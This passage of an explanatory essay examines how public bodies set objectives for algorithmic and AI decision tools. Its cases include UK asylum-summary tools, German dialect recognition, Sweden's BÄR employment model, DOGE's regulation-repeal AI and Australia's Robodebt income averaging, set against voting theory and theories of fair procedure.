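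The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. It also campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it has reason to present the figures in the worst light, though the failure rates come from the Home Office. A ban would return caseworkers to a process in which, by the inspectors' count, nearly half of decisions fell below the official standard. Those failings do not justify adding another source of error, but they mean that the tools, like Elsa, need to be tested by comparing work done with and without them, and that this comparison needs to include unvetted summaries.

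The inspector could carry out such a comparison, but he has announced no plans to. In his 2026 report, he described AI in asylum casework as in its infancy and the reliability of policy search as "varied". His team finished gathering evidence in 2025, before the summary tool was generally released, and only six of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had used it. According to EIN, the Home Office accepted all three of his recommendations, including one to make quality a key part of decisions again alongside productivity. In November 2026, the *Current inspections* web page of his office, ICIBI, listed three live inspections, none about the AI tools, and ICIBI's plan for 2026–27 includes no inspection of them.

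### Dialect recognition in Germany

Germany has used software on a narrower question since 2017. An applicant without valid identity papers describes a picture in their own language for about two minutes, and the program estimates the dialect, for example 70 per cent Levantine Arabic. The caseworker can compare the result with the country the applicant claims to come from. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees reported an error rate of about 20 per cent at first and about 15 per cent by late 2018, though the software may have improved since then. Developers can at least measure its errors by testing it on speakers whose dialect they know.

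An error rate of 15 per cent can mislead a caseworker when most applicants are honest. Suppose 1,000 people say they are Syrian, 960 of them truthfully, and the program is wrong 15 per cent of the time for both honest and dishonest applicants. It would contradict 144 honest applicants and 34 dishonest ones, so about four in five of the people it contradicted would be telling the truth. A caseworker could reasonably treat the result as a reason to ask more questions, but not as proof of a lie. Even a perfect program would identify only a dialect, and someone who grew up near a border or in a refugee camp abroad may speak the dialect of another country.

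## What automation shows and what it hides

A caseworker can refuse an asylum seeker without being able to say exactly why. Some scholars think automation can help, because people have to write down what they want before they can program a computer to do it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about tools that choose among people, such as job applicants or defendants seeking bail.

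If a company keeps hiring men for its sales jobs, a court may struggle to find out why. The manager can lie, or may not know his own reasons. If the company uses machine learning, one program, the "trainer", uses past data to build another, the "screener", which scores applicants. The company must choose in advance what the screener should predict, such as sales revenue, and which data the trainer should use. An investigator can ask whether revenue was a reasonable choice. She can also change one detail of an application and run the screener again to see whether the score changes, which she can't do with a manager.

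Extended to public decisions in general, the argument goes like this:

1. People who automate a decision have to give the algorithm an explicit objective.
2. Other people can inspect that objective.
3. Inspection leads to better decisions.

Kleinberg and colleagues say the benefits of automation depend on rules that require organisations to keep their training data and other records and to let investigators examine them. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

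### Does an algorithm need an explicit objective?

An optimising program requires its users to specify a goal. Conservation planners can't train CAPTAIN without a reward or run Marxan without targets. A language model's users don't have to specify one. Developers train the model to predict text and to give answers that people rate highly, but neither objective defines what matters in an asylum claim. An official can type "summarise this interview" and get a fluent page without anyone having decided which facts the page must include.

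An explicit objective can also leave out part of what people want. Diane Coyle, in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, describes the algorithm that produced UK school grades when the pandemic stopped exams. Teachers had predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each class. The algorithm gave most weight to the school's grades in previous years, so a brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a university place. The designers exempted small classes, which had too little data, and this spared many expensive private schools. The government did not want to increase inequality, but the aim it had built in, preventing grade inflation, conflicted with fairness to individual pupils.

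### Can other people inspect it?

The government had not stated that aim publicly beforehand, and Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned of the consequences if it had. The UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also permits some secrecy. Those bodies can withhold information that could harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game a system.

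Publishing an algorithm does not guarantee that people will understand it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code alone, so an inspector has to run it, which takes the program, suitable data and some skill. Even a short formula can mislead readers, as the draft kidney formula did by giving 40 per cent of the weight to antibodies most patients don't have. In practice, most people depend on a journalist or researcher with the access and time to examine an algorithm.

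### Does inspection improve decisions?

Automation can reveal options nobody knew were available. In New York, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm that separates high-risk from low-risk defendants could in principle cut the number of people jailed before trial by 42 per cent with no increase in crime. Coyle notes that such an algorithm might also recommend denying bail to a higher proportion of people from minority groups. Designers could require equal proportions, and some scholars expect that the algorithm would still do better than judges. A city could use the algorithm to calculate how many more people it would have to jail to meet that requirement, but it would still have to decide whether to impose it.

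Inspection can also fail to change anything. Coyle says governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of what their policies achieve, despite plenty of guidance on how to do it. The government did replace the school grades with the ones teachers had predicted, after a few days of uproar. But the pupils were reacting to their own results, which they could see without understanding the formula. The government then abandoned its control on grade inflation instead of looking for a better balance. Inspection seems most likely to improve a decision when the people harmed can see the harm and put pressure on whoever is responsible.

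### Conflicts between measures and conflicts between values

Kleinberg and colleagues also say that if admitting more minority students to a college would lower average first-year grades, an algorithm "precisely quantifies" the trade-off. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that a trade-off between two properties of a model is not the same as a conflict between two values.

The technical trade-off follows from simple logic. Let *H* be all the models that the designers could use, and *C* the models in *H* that meet some extra condition, such as equal error rates for two groups. Every model in *C* is also in *H*, so

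lowest prediction error in *C* ≥ lowest prediction error in *H*

Adding a condition can therefore never improve the best available accuracy, and it may reduce it. Sometimes accuracy barely drops, because many different models predict about equally well and one of them may meet the condition. Fazelpour gives three reasons why, even when accuracy drops a lot, people may lose nothing they care about.

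A model may accurately predict something other than what its users need to know. One US health system used patients' expected costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Black patients tended to generate lower costs than white patients with the same needs, so the model underestimated how ill they were even though it predicted costs well. A correction could improve the estimates of need and treat Black patients more fairly, even while making the cost predictions less accurate.

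People may also make better decisions with a less accurate model. Suppose one model is right in 90 cases out of 100 but gives no reasons, so officials accept all its answers. Another is right in 85 cases and shows its reasoning, which officials use to correct ten of its 15 mistakes. If they don't change any of its correct answers, they will get 95 cases right. Explanations don't always help, however, and Fazelpour cites research in which certain explanations made experts less vigilant.

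Effects can also change over time. A bank that equalises lending between two groups may accept some loss of accuracy to make its lending fairer. But if the extra borrowers can't repay, their credit records will suffer and the gap between the groups may grow, which would make the outcome less fair in the long run.

Fazelpour accepts that real conflicts of value remain and that this wider view exposes new ones. For example, giving people more chances to contest a decision can delay it. The argument is strongest where the data poorly reflect what people care about. Amsterdam measured Smart Check's accuracy against labels that relied on its own staff's judgement, so lower accuracy might have meant only less agreement with the staff. The argument is weaker for transplants, because two patients would still need the same kidney even if a better measure of benefit changed who should get it.

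### Agreeing without agreeing why

Explicit objectives may also do harm. Coyle observes that many policies are compromises between people with different goals, and that "Compromises work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions." During the pandemic, a government could set criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether its ultimate aim was to save jobs or to get its money back. To have an algorithm choose the firms, it would have had to pick one aim or give each a weight. That might have restarted an argument the politicians had avoided.

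The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends this kind of avoidance in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). He describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do but not on why. For example, someone who wants to protect an endangered species because humans have duties to nature can support the same law as someone who wants to protect it because it might yield a medicine.

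His main example is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had the evidence to link small differences in sentences to crime rates. The commission adopted neither theory and based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

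Sunstein thinks such agreements help people with different convictions live together. The losers in a case "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has ruled that their deepest beliefs are wrong. The agreements also leave room for people to change their minds, and they suit officials with little time. But Sunstein admits that the commission may have built old ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. He is writing mainly about judges, and he accepts that grand theories have a place in democratic politics.

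His examples count against part of Coyle's worry. Sentencing guidelines and speed limits are precise rules, even though their supporters disagree about the reasons for them. A points formula can work the same way. Doctors could support the 2014 US kidney rule because it added years of life, or because older patients still received most of the transplants. Disagreement is a bigger problem when people use a computer to find the best rule, because they have to define "best". The researchers who searched for new weights for allocating kidneys needed the committee's goals before they could start.

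People can also agree on words without agreeing on what to do in particular cases. Sunstein notes that legislators often require regulations to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave others to work out what those words mean. When an agency automates decisions under such a law, a programmer may have to work that out.

### Tragic choices

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied a harsher form of vagueness in *Tragic Choices* (1978), which is about scarce goods whose distribution causes great suffering or death. Syrett explains in *Rationing and the Problem of Legitimacy* (2009) that an irreconcilable conflict of values makes these choices tragic, and that Calabresi and Bobbitt's model case was access to dialysis machines.

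Calabresi and Bobbitt separate the decision about how much of a good to provide from the decision about who gets it. Fleck (1992), in *Just Health Care Rationing*, illustrates this with coal mines. A society may save money on mine safety, knowing that some miners will die as a result. After an accident, it may spare almost no expense on a rescue that will probably fail. The rescue lets people believe that they treat life as priceless, as long as nobody compares the spending on safety with the spending on rescue.

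Such arrangements tend to break down when people notice them. In *Cost Containment and Cost Shifting*, Orentlicher (2015) sees this pattern in American health insurance. In the 1990s insurers controlled costs by limiting patients' choice of doctors and requiring approval to see a specialist. Patients rebelled, so insurers dropped these limits and made patients pay more of each bill instead. Many people then put off seeing a doctor, and by 2015 they were rebelling against that too. He expects insurers to find another hidden form of rationing.

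If this account is right, writing down the weights may make a rule harder to sustain, because the losers can see exactly why they lost. Calabresi wrote in 1980 that he was sceptical of spelling out a precise set of goals in an open society (Hackney, 2014, *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*). A published formula may also reveal only one of the two decisions. Patients can learn from the kidney formula how OPTN ranks them, but not why there are so few kidneys or why a hospital refused to put someone on the list.

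### Who benefits from vagueness?

Fleck replies that hidden rationing usually suits people who already have power. In Britain in the early 1980s, only about 35 per cent of the patients who could have benefited from dialysis received it. Doctors generally did not offer it to people over 65, or to people over 55 who also had a condition such as diabetes or heart disease, though no written rule excluded them. Doctors told these patients that medicine could do nothing more for them, so the patients had no reason to complain. The doctors knew this was false, and Fleck doubts that a 57-year-old doctor with diabetes would have accepted going without dialysis.

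Fleck's other example is a dye that US hospitals used in about ten million X-ray examinations a year. It cost $10 per examination, and about 300 patients a year died from a reaction to it. A $100 dye would have reduced the deaths to about 30. Switching everyone would have cost around an extra $900 million a year, or $3.3 million for each life saved, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to pay. But Fleck thinks that if a hospital has no stated policy, educated and assertive patients will ask for the safer dye and get it, while others receive the cheap one.

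Written rules can also favour the powerful. Fleck expects interest groups to shape any rationing rules that legislators write, which is why he wants citizens to deliberate about them directly. Vagueness sometimes helps weaker people too, since it lets a sympathetic official make an exception. Still, patients can challenge a written rule, whereas the British patients did not know a rule existed.

The sentencing commissioners in Sunstein's example published their guidelines without resolving their philosophical differences, whereas the British doctors concealed their dialysis decisions. A public body can leave its reasons partly unsettled and still publish the rule it applies and what happens to the people affected.

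### Ways of losing track of what happened

A public body may be unable to publish that last part, even if it wants to. Sometimes it records outcomes for only one branch of a decision, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Suppose that 1,000 shops apply to a city for loans and officials approve 600. Of these, 540 repay and 60 default. The city never learns what the other 400 would have done. Here are two possibilities:

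| | Would have repaid | Would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| The officials were good judges | 100 | 300 |
| They chose no better than chance | 360 | 40 |

The city's records are the same in both cases, although lending to everyone would have added 300 defaults in the first and only 40 in the second, where the officials turned away 360 sound businesses. If the officials noticed warning signs at interviews but didn't write them down, a model trained on the 600 loans could make things worse by predicting a default rate of about 10 per cent for the refused shops when the true rate was 75 per cent.

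The city could lend to a random sample of the shops it would normally refuse. It could also compare officials who are randomly assigned similar cases, an approach that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe. If a strict official approves 600 of 1,000 shops with 60 defaults, and a lenient one approves 800 of 1,000 with 110, the extra 200 shops had about 50 defaults, or 25 per cent. This assumes that the lenient official would approve every shop the strict one would, and it can't be used to estimate defaults among the 200 shops that both would refuse.

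Helping people can also distort the records. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give the example of an employment office that supports people at high risk of long-term unemployment. If the support works, a model trained on the results may class similar people as low-risk, and the office may stop helping them. Amsterdam's Smart Check had selective labels of the first kind, because it learned only from applications that staff had chosen to investigate.

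The objective can also leave out harms. When the US tax authority chooses whom to audit, it can predict how likely people are to have misreported their income or how much they misreported. For example, one taxpayer might have a 60 per cent chance of having underpaid by $500, and another a 20 per cent chance of having underpaid by $50,000. A model that predicts likelihood would rank the first taxpayer higher, while one that predicts the amount would rank the second much higher, because auditing them would recover $10,000 on average rather than $300. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues report that switching from likelihood to the amount misreported made the distribution of audits considerably fairer between rich and poor. Neither version counts the weeks an honest taxpayer might spend looking for receipts, just as the cost map for Madagascar did not count what local people would lose.

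Averages can hide a group that does badly. Suppose an office automates its benefit claims and the average wait falls from 20 days to 16. If the 90 per cent of claimants who apply online now wait an average of 14 days, the 10 per cent who apply on paper wait an average of 34. Officials who look only at the overall average will call the project a success. In the UK liver scheme, deaths on the waiting list fell while livers shifted from younger patients to older ones.

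Omissions from summaries are easy to undercount. Imagine 100 summaries, ten with an invented fact and ten with a missing one. Readers who check every sentence against the source will find all ten inventions and perhaps none of the omissions. The developer will conclude that invention is the main problem and might instruct the model to leave out anything uncertain, which could lead to more omissions. Omissions are likely to go unreported to the Home Office's email inbox for errors in asylum summaries.

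### Public algorithm registers

Many governments have tried to make automation more visible by publishing registers of the algorithms they use. The UK created a standard template and a public repository in November 2021, according to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page on the OECD's AI policy site. Public bodies were slow to use it until the government made it compulsory for central departments. In May 2025 the repository held 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counts 136 records from 73 public bodies.

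It is hard to say how complete the register is because nobody has a full list of the tools. It certainly has gaps. For example, the Home Office put both of its asylum tools into general use before adding them to the register.

Since February 2025, Australia has required government bodies to publish statements about their use of AI, rather than a record for each tool. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many departments' statements were hard to find or uninformative. The researchers found no statement for 30 bodies that may fall under the policy. Some of the statements they found met the formal requirements but contained nothing useful to the public.

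Registers have made more systems public, but there is little evidence that they have changed decisions. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the UK government evaluated in March 2026 how well its records improve public understanding and trust, and will use the findings to plan future reporting. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city register, concludes that registers do not yet provide enough transparency to support accountability. It suggests that they may help officials find out which algorithms their own organisation has and who is responsible for them.

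## Who should settle the goal

Somebody has to choose an algorithm's objective before a public register can list it. Elected politicians, expert officials or the people affected by the decisions could make that choice. A public body could also ask everyone what they want and combine the answers by a fixed rule.

### Politicians and officials

Nelson argues in Issues in Science and Technology that experts can't work out in advance what goals citizens will have, because people form their goals by negotiating, trying things and changing course. He wants elected governments to set goals for AI in this way, helped by public forums where people learn about a technology before saying what they want from it. Voters can also remove a government whose goals they dislike.

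However, legislatures rarely go into enough detail. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) gives the example of the US Clean Air Act, which sets broad aims such as less pollution and better health. The Environmental Protection Agency then has to weigh health against economic cost, and a programmer would not find that weight in the Act. Legislators don't have time to vote on every number, but they can vote on the most important ones, or have an agency bring its finished proposal back to them, as happened with the Great Barrier Reef.

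Expert agencies have more time and knowledge. An official who has studied a pollutant for ten years knows which trade-offs are real, and can treat similar cases alike from one election to the next. But she cannot work out how much a factory should spend to save a life just from knowing how many people the pollutant kills. Hofweber and colleagues add that regulators hear more from organised industries than from poor neighbourhoods, that the reasons for their decisions are often hard to recover afterwards, and that old rules are hard to reopen when facts or values change.

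Defenders of agencies can reply that Hofweber and colleagues exaggerate the secrecy. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the final version, and courts can overturn a poorly explained rule. The reply depends on officials having their own reasons to give, which becomes less certain when software selects or drafts the rules.

### The people affected

People who live with a decision suffer the consequences of mistakes, and they often know things that officials don't. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) reports that when Denmark built a tool to predict how long people would stay unemployed, the most predictive factor was the jobseeker's own estimate.

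It is hard to say who counts as affected. A welfare rule affects applicants, people too discouraged to apply, and taxpayers, and their interests conflict. The people who come to meetings may also differ from those who don't. These are reasons to give affected people a defined share of the decision rather than all of it. The US kidney hearings came close to this, since objections changed the basic design but a committee still wrote the rule. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients could only advise, and the city carried on without its consent.

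How much say people should have in the goal depends partly on whether they can leave. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish "exit", the ability to stop using a system, from "voice", the ability to change it by speaking up. Someone who dislikes a music app's recommendations can delete the app, but a person who needs welfare can't choose a different welfare office, so the case for giving that person a voice is much stronger.

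### Adding up preferences

Hofweber and colleagues propose a more mechanical method. An AI model would represent each group with a stake in a regulation, learning the group's preferences from what members enter in an app. The system would combine these preferences using a published rule and recommend a decision to a regulator, who could reject it but might have to say why. Nobody has built such a system for regulation. The method's main attraction is that anyone could see how much each group's views counted and rerun the calculation if the facts changed.

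The choice of voting rule can affect how fair a decision is. Hofweber and colleagues describe a town deciding whether to put several polluting power plants in one neighbourhood or spread them out. In a majority vote, people who live elsewhere can outvote the neighbourhood that would get the plants. They suggest that it might be fairer to count votes in proportion to how badly the decision would affect each voter.

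Whether that helps depends on how much harm the plants do together. Suppose there are five plants and five neighbourhoods of 100 people, and one plant does each resident one unit of harm. If putting all five plants in one neighbourhood does each resident there five units, spreading them out would spare those 100 people four units each and cost the other 400 people one unit each. The weighted vote is then tied at 400 to 400. Spreading the plants wins only if five together do more than five times the harm of one. The weighted vote minimises total harm, so it protects the unlucky neighbourhood only when that reduces the total.

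With three or more options, majority voting can fail to produce a winner at all. Suppose that three members of a housing committee are deciding what an algorithm should put first when it ranks applicants for flats:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Waiting time | Medical need | Children |
| Tom | Medical need | Children | Waiting time |
| Aisha | Children | Waiting time | Medical need |

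Maria and Aisha prefer waiting time to medical need. Maria and Tom prefer medical need to children. Tom and Aisha prefer children to waiting time. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the committee's is circular, so the chair can get any result she likes by choosing the order of the votes. If she first puts waiting time against medical need, and then the winner against children, children wins. If she starts with medical need against children, waiting time wins, and if she starts with children against waiting time, medical need wins.

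### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not confined to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, and set three further conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on where they place Z.
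- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

No rule meets all of these conditions, whether a clerk or an AI system applies it. Majority voting still works well when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, so the theorem does not prove that every vote produces a cycle or that group decisions are meaningless. If three officials favour cut-offs of 40, 50 and 65 for a grant, 50 will beat any alternative, because two of them prefer it to anything lower and two prefer it to anything higher. Preferences about a single threshold often fit this pattern, but preferences about how to weight several aims often don't.

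A public body can also give up one of the conditions. Many points systems give up the second, so adding or removing a third option can change which of the other two comes out ahead. Or the body can ask how strongly people feel, since Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank the options. Adding up ratings avoids the circle, but it requires assuming that a 10 from Tom means the same as a 10 from Aisha.

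Developers make similar assumptions when they train an AI system on people's feedback and average it into one reward, as in the plan to include local communities in CAPTAIN's training. Suppose 250 residents compare two plans for a park, and 150 firmly want a playground while 100 just as firmly want a quiet garden. The usual statistical model gives the playground a lead of ln(150/100), or about 0.41 points. It would give the same lead if all 250 residents were nearly indifferent and each had a 60 per cent chance of picking the playground, so nobody could tell from the reward that 100 people strongly objected.

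If each supporter of the garden answered twice, the count would be 200 to 150 and the garden would lead by 0.29 points. The developers would have changed the winner by deciding how many answers to accept from each person, a choice they might have seen as a detail of data collection.

### When the objective itself is vague

Sometimes people agree on a word, such as "safe", but not on what it requires. Dobbe and colleagues compare three ways of understanding this vagueness:

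| View | Usual response |
|---|---|
| There is an exact boundary between safe and unsafe, but we don't know where it is | Study people's choices to learn their preferences |
| Human values are too varied for any one scheme to capture | Refuse systems that impose one |
| A word means what a community agrees that it means | Agree on definitions and measures of fair outcomes |

They think each response is useful but incomplete. People's choices may be hard to observe, or observing them may require intrusive surveillance. Refusing a system does not produce a better one, and an agreed definition can leave out people who had no part in the agreement.

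An ambulance service might call its dispatch software safe if the average wait is under eight minutes, or if nobody waits more than 20 minutes. The first definition could favour cities, and the second could favour remote villages. Engineers need mathematics to find out whether the software meets either definition, but they can't use it to choose between them. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers and the people affected to deliberate at every stage, from defining the problem to running the finished system. Dissenters should be able to reopen earlier choices, and not building the system should remain an option.

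This is a good reason to distrust a safety score that only engineers have discussed, but it is less helpful to an official who has to decide soon. As in Amsterdam, doing without the software would mean relying on the old process.

### Agreeing on a fair procedure

People who can't agree on a goal may still agree on a fair way to choose one. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a well-known version of this idea for health insurers and public health services, which have to refuse some treatments. They called it "accountability for reasonableness", and it has four conditions:

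- **Publicity:** the organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

A health service gives a relevant reason if it refuses a drug because the money would save more lives elsewhere, but not if it refuses because a minister dislikes the manufacturer. The severity of a patient's illness is also relevant, but the four conditions don't determine how much it should count against cost. Two health services could therefore meet all four and reach opposite decisions about the same drug. Daniels and Sabin could reply that they never promised a single right answer, and that patients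 who lose can at least see why and argue back.

De Fine Licht builds on this approach for public AI systems, adding that the procedure should include marginalised groups and help people who are unused to technical debate. Before deliberation, officials should try to shorten the list of options by dropping any system that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. They should also drop any system that is worse than another on every reasonable reading of a vague term such as "transparency", or that is clearly worse overall than some alternative, even if they can't rank the rest. The remaining options go to structured deliberation and then a vote.

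### The Swedish employment service

De Fine Licht applies his framework to BÄR, a tool the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to decide who gets a support programme called Prepare and Match. It predicts each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sorts people into those too close to the job market to need the programme, those suited to it, and those who need more intensive help. Caseworkers formally decide, but their instructions are mostly to follow the tool.

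BÄR uses a neural network, and staff can't follow its reasoning directly. This is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because Swedish authorities have to justify decisions about individuals. The service added software that explains each prediction afterwards, but it can give different explanations for the same prediction. The service also tested simpler models:

| Model | Accuracy | Can people follow its reasoning? |
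|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 57% | Not applicable |
| Linear model | 66% | Yes |
| Neural network | 68% | No |
| Decision tree combined with six linear models | 74% | Yes |

On these figures, the first test should remove the neural network, because the combined model is both more accurate and easier to understand. De Fine Licht instead compares the network only with the simple linear model, finds each is better at something, and introduces the combined model later as a possible technical improvement. He even suggests that the service could have good reasons to keep the network, since the government had told agencies to adopt AI and it is debatable whether the simpler models count as AI. In his discussion, however, he says the framework might have favoured the combined model.

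His hesitation exposes a weakness in the method. If officials add "uses AI" to accuracy and clarity as a criterion, the network is again best at something and passes the first test. They could keep almost any system in contention this way, so somebody has to settle the list of criteria before the elimination starts. Comparing the models can't resolve a disagreement about the scope of that list.

The elimination stage can also involve more weighing than it seems to. De Fine Licht suggests that the network may be clearly worse than the simple linear model once legality and democracy count, because two extra percentage points of accuracy are not enough to compensate. But the service makes hundreds of thousands of these decisions a year. In 200,000 decisions, two points would mean 4,000 more correct predictions, which a reasonable person might think worth some loss of clarity.

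Re-employment rates differ between groups, so no choice of model would settle which measure of fairness to use. De Fine Licht would refer that question to a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, employers, unions and various experts. A vote would produce a decision, but he does not specify how many seats each group should have or which voting rule to use. If the members split over three fairness measures as the housing committee split over its three aims, the result could again depend on the order of the votes.

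The framework could therefore have improved the choice of model and settled the fairness question once someone had chosen the committee and its voting rule. The service had none of these procedures when it introduced BÄR, so the case illustrates the framework but does not test it.

A later version by de Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, adds the principle that avoiding a harm matters more than providing an equally large benefit. This would favour protecting people from wrongly losing their benefits over serving everyone else slightly faster. But officials would still need to know how much more a harm counts. De Fine Licht and Folland set their weight by adjusting it until it gave consistent results in standard philosophical examples, and the public might prefer a different weight.

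### AI and the repeal of US regulations

In 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk initially led, built an AI tool to choose federal regulations for repeal. beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* quotes a Washington Post report on a presentation dated 1 July. The tool was meant to review about 200,000 regulations and find those that the law no longer required. DOGE wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026.

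The general aim came from an elected president, Donald Trump, who had promised during his campaign to scale back government rules (E&E News, *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*). But Congress, also elected, passed the laws under which agencies wrote those rules. The 50 per cent figure appeared before agencies had finished their own lists of rules to cut, which were due in September (Fox Business, *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*). If the aim was to remove rules that the law no longer required, the review should have determined how many to cut.

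The legal test is also less neutral than it sounds. Suppose a law tells an agency to keep lorries safe but doesn't mention brakes. It doesn't strictly require a rule on brake inspections, but Congress gave the agency the power to make one.

Another tool, SweetREX, had more openly political criteria. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), which draws on government records, reports that the tool looked for rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications, among other things. A rule that cost companies $10 million but prevented $50 million worth of injuries would meet the first criterion, and SweetREX would flag it for repeal unless another criterion counted benefits.

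Official records describe a similar effort across government. *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, published by Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the administration, describes a February 2025 guide in which the General Services Administration called on agencies to use AI to categorise new administration documents by content and by the administration's priorities. The group also obtained an email from the housing department about spreadsheets that marked clauses for removal "based on established criteria", and infers that AI helped to produce the spreadsheets.

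### Reasons and public comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency that wants to make, change or repeal a regulation normally has to publish its proposal, consider public comments and explain its final decision. It can skip the comments in some cases, for example if it has "good cause". Courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts without an adequate explanation.

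An agency therefore can't justify a repeal just by saying that its software picked the rule. If the software is a language model, it can also generate reasons, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether those reasons produced the recommendation or were made up afterwards.

The Transportation Department now wants AI to help write rules as well. In January 2026 ProPublica reported on a demonstration in which a presenter told staff that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the actual regulation was missing. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

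Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the department didn't need perfect or even very good rules: "We want good enough." He set this success criterion in an internal meeting. The demonstration's presenter reportedly called most of the text in the preambles to rules "word salad". But a court will read the preamble most closely, because that is where an agency explains its reasons and answers comments.

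AI can also change how an agency reads those comments. Jacobin reports that SweetREX, an AI tool, could process more than 100,000 of them in under half an hour. This could help staff find an engineer's warning among 50,000 copies of a form letter, but it could also bury the warning in a summary of what most people said.

Supporters of the drafting plan emphasise speed, because complex rules can take years to write and people may die while a good safety rule is delayed. Some academics told ProPublica that AI could be a useful research assistant if experts supervised it closely. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to check the drafts.

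Defenders of the wider campaign point to its results. A White House spokesman, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's DOJ Losing Court Fights Over DOGE, Musk Secrecy*, credited DOGE with helping to achieve "unprecedented and historic levels of deregulation". *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's 2026 plan targets 702 rules and projects savings of $1.5 trillion. Those 702 rules are far fewer than 100,000, though the two figures may measure different things. A cost-savings figure also leaves out whatever the public loses when a rule is removed.

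Courts may decide how far agencies can go in using AI. Former federal officials have warned that judges could overturn actions linked to AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But courts usually review whether an agency followed the law and explained its decision, and an agency can do both while pursuing a poor goal.

Of Daniels and Sabin's conditions, publicity was the most clearly unmet, because the public learned about the tools' criteria largely through leaks and records requests. With each proposed repeal, an agency could publish the instructions it gave the software. People could then object that the software had counted a rule's costs and ignored its benefits, and the agency would have to answer them before repealing the rule.

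## Who answers for the decision

A US court can make an agency explain why it repealed a rule, even if software selected the rule for repeal. People who have lost money or a home through a bad decision usually want not only an explanation but also for the public body to repair the damage and for whoever caused it to face consequences. After two well-documented scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, governments paid large sums to the victims but imposed few penalties on individuals.

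### Income averaging in Australia

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The software, which did not rely on machine learning, compared the income each person had declared to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, it sent the person a request for an explanation.

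Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. If someone did not reply, or only confirmed the total, the software spread it evenly over the period the employer had given. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that, for a full year, the software assigned one twenty-sixth of the income to each fortnight.

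Suppose Priya is out of work for the first half of the year, then finds a job and stops claiming benefits. In this simplified benefit system, each dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight reduces her benefit by 60 cents.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What Priya earned | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| What the software assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$0 |

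The software calculates that her benefit in the first half of the year should have been 550 − 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$40. It therefore finds an overpayment of A$510 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,630. Priya owes nothing, but with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty the demand comes to A$7,293.

Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission into the scheme, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it suited students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

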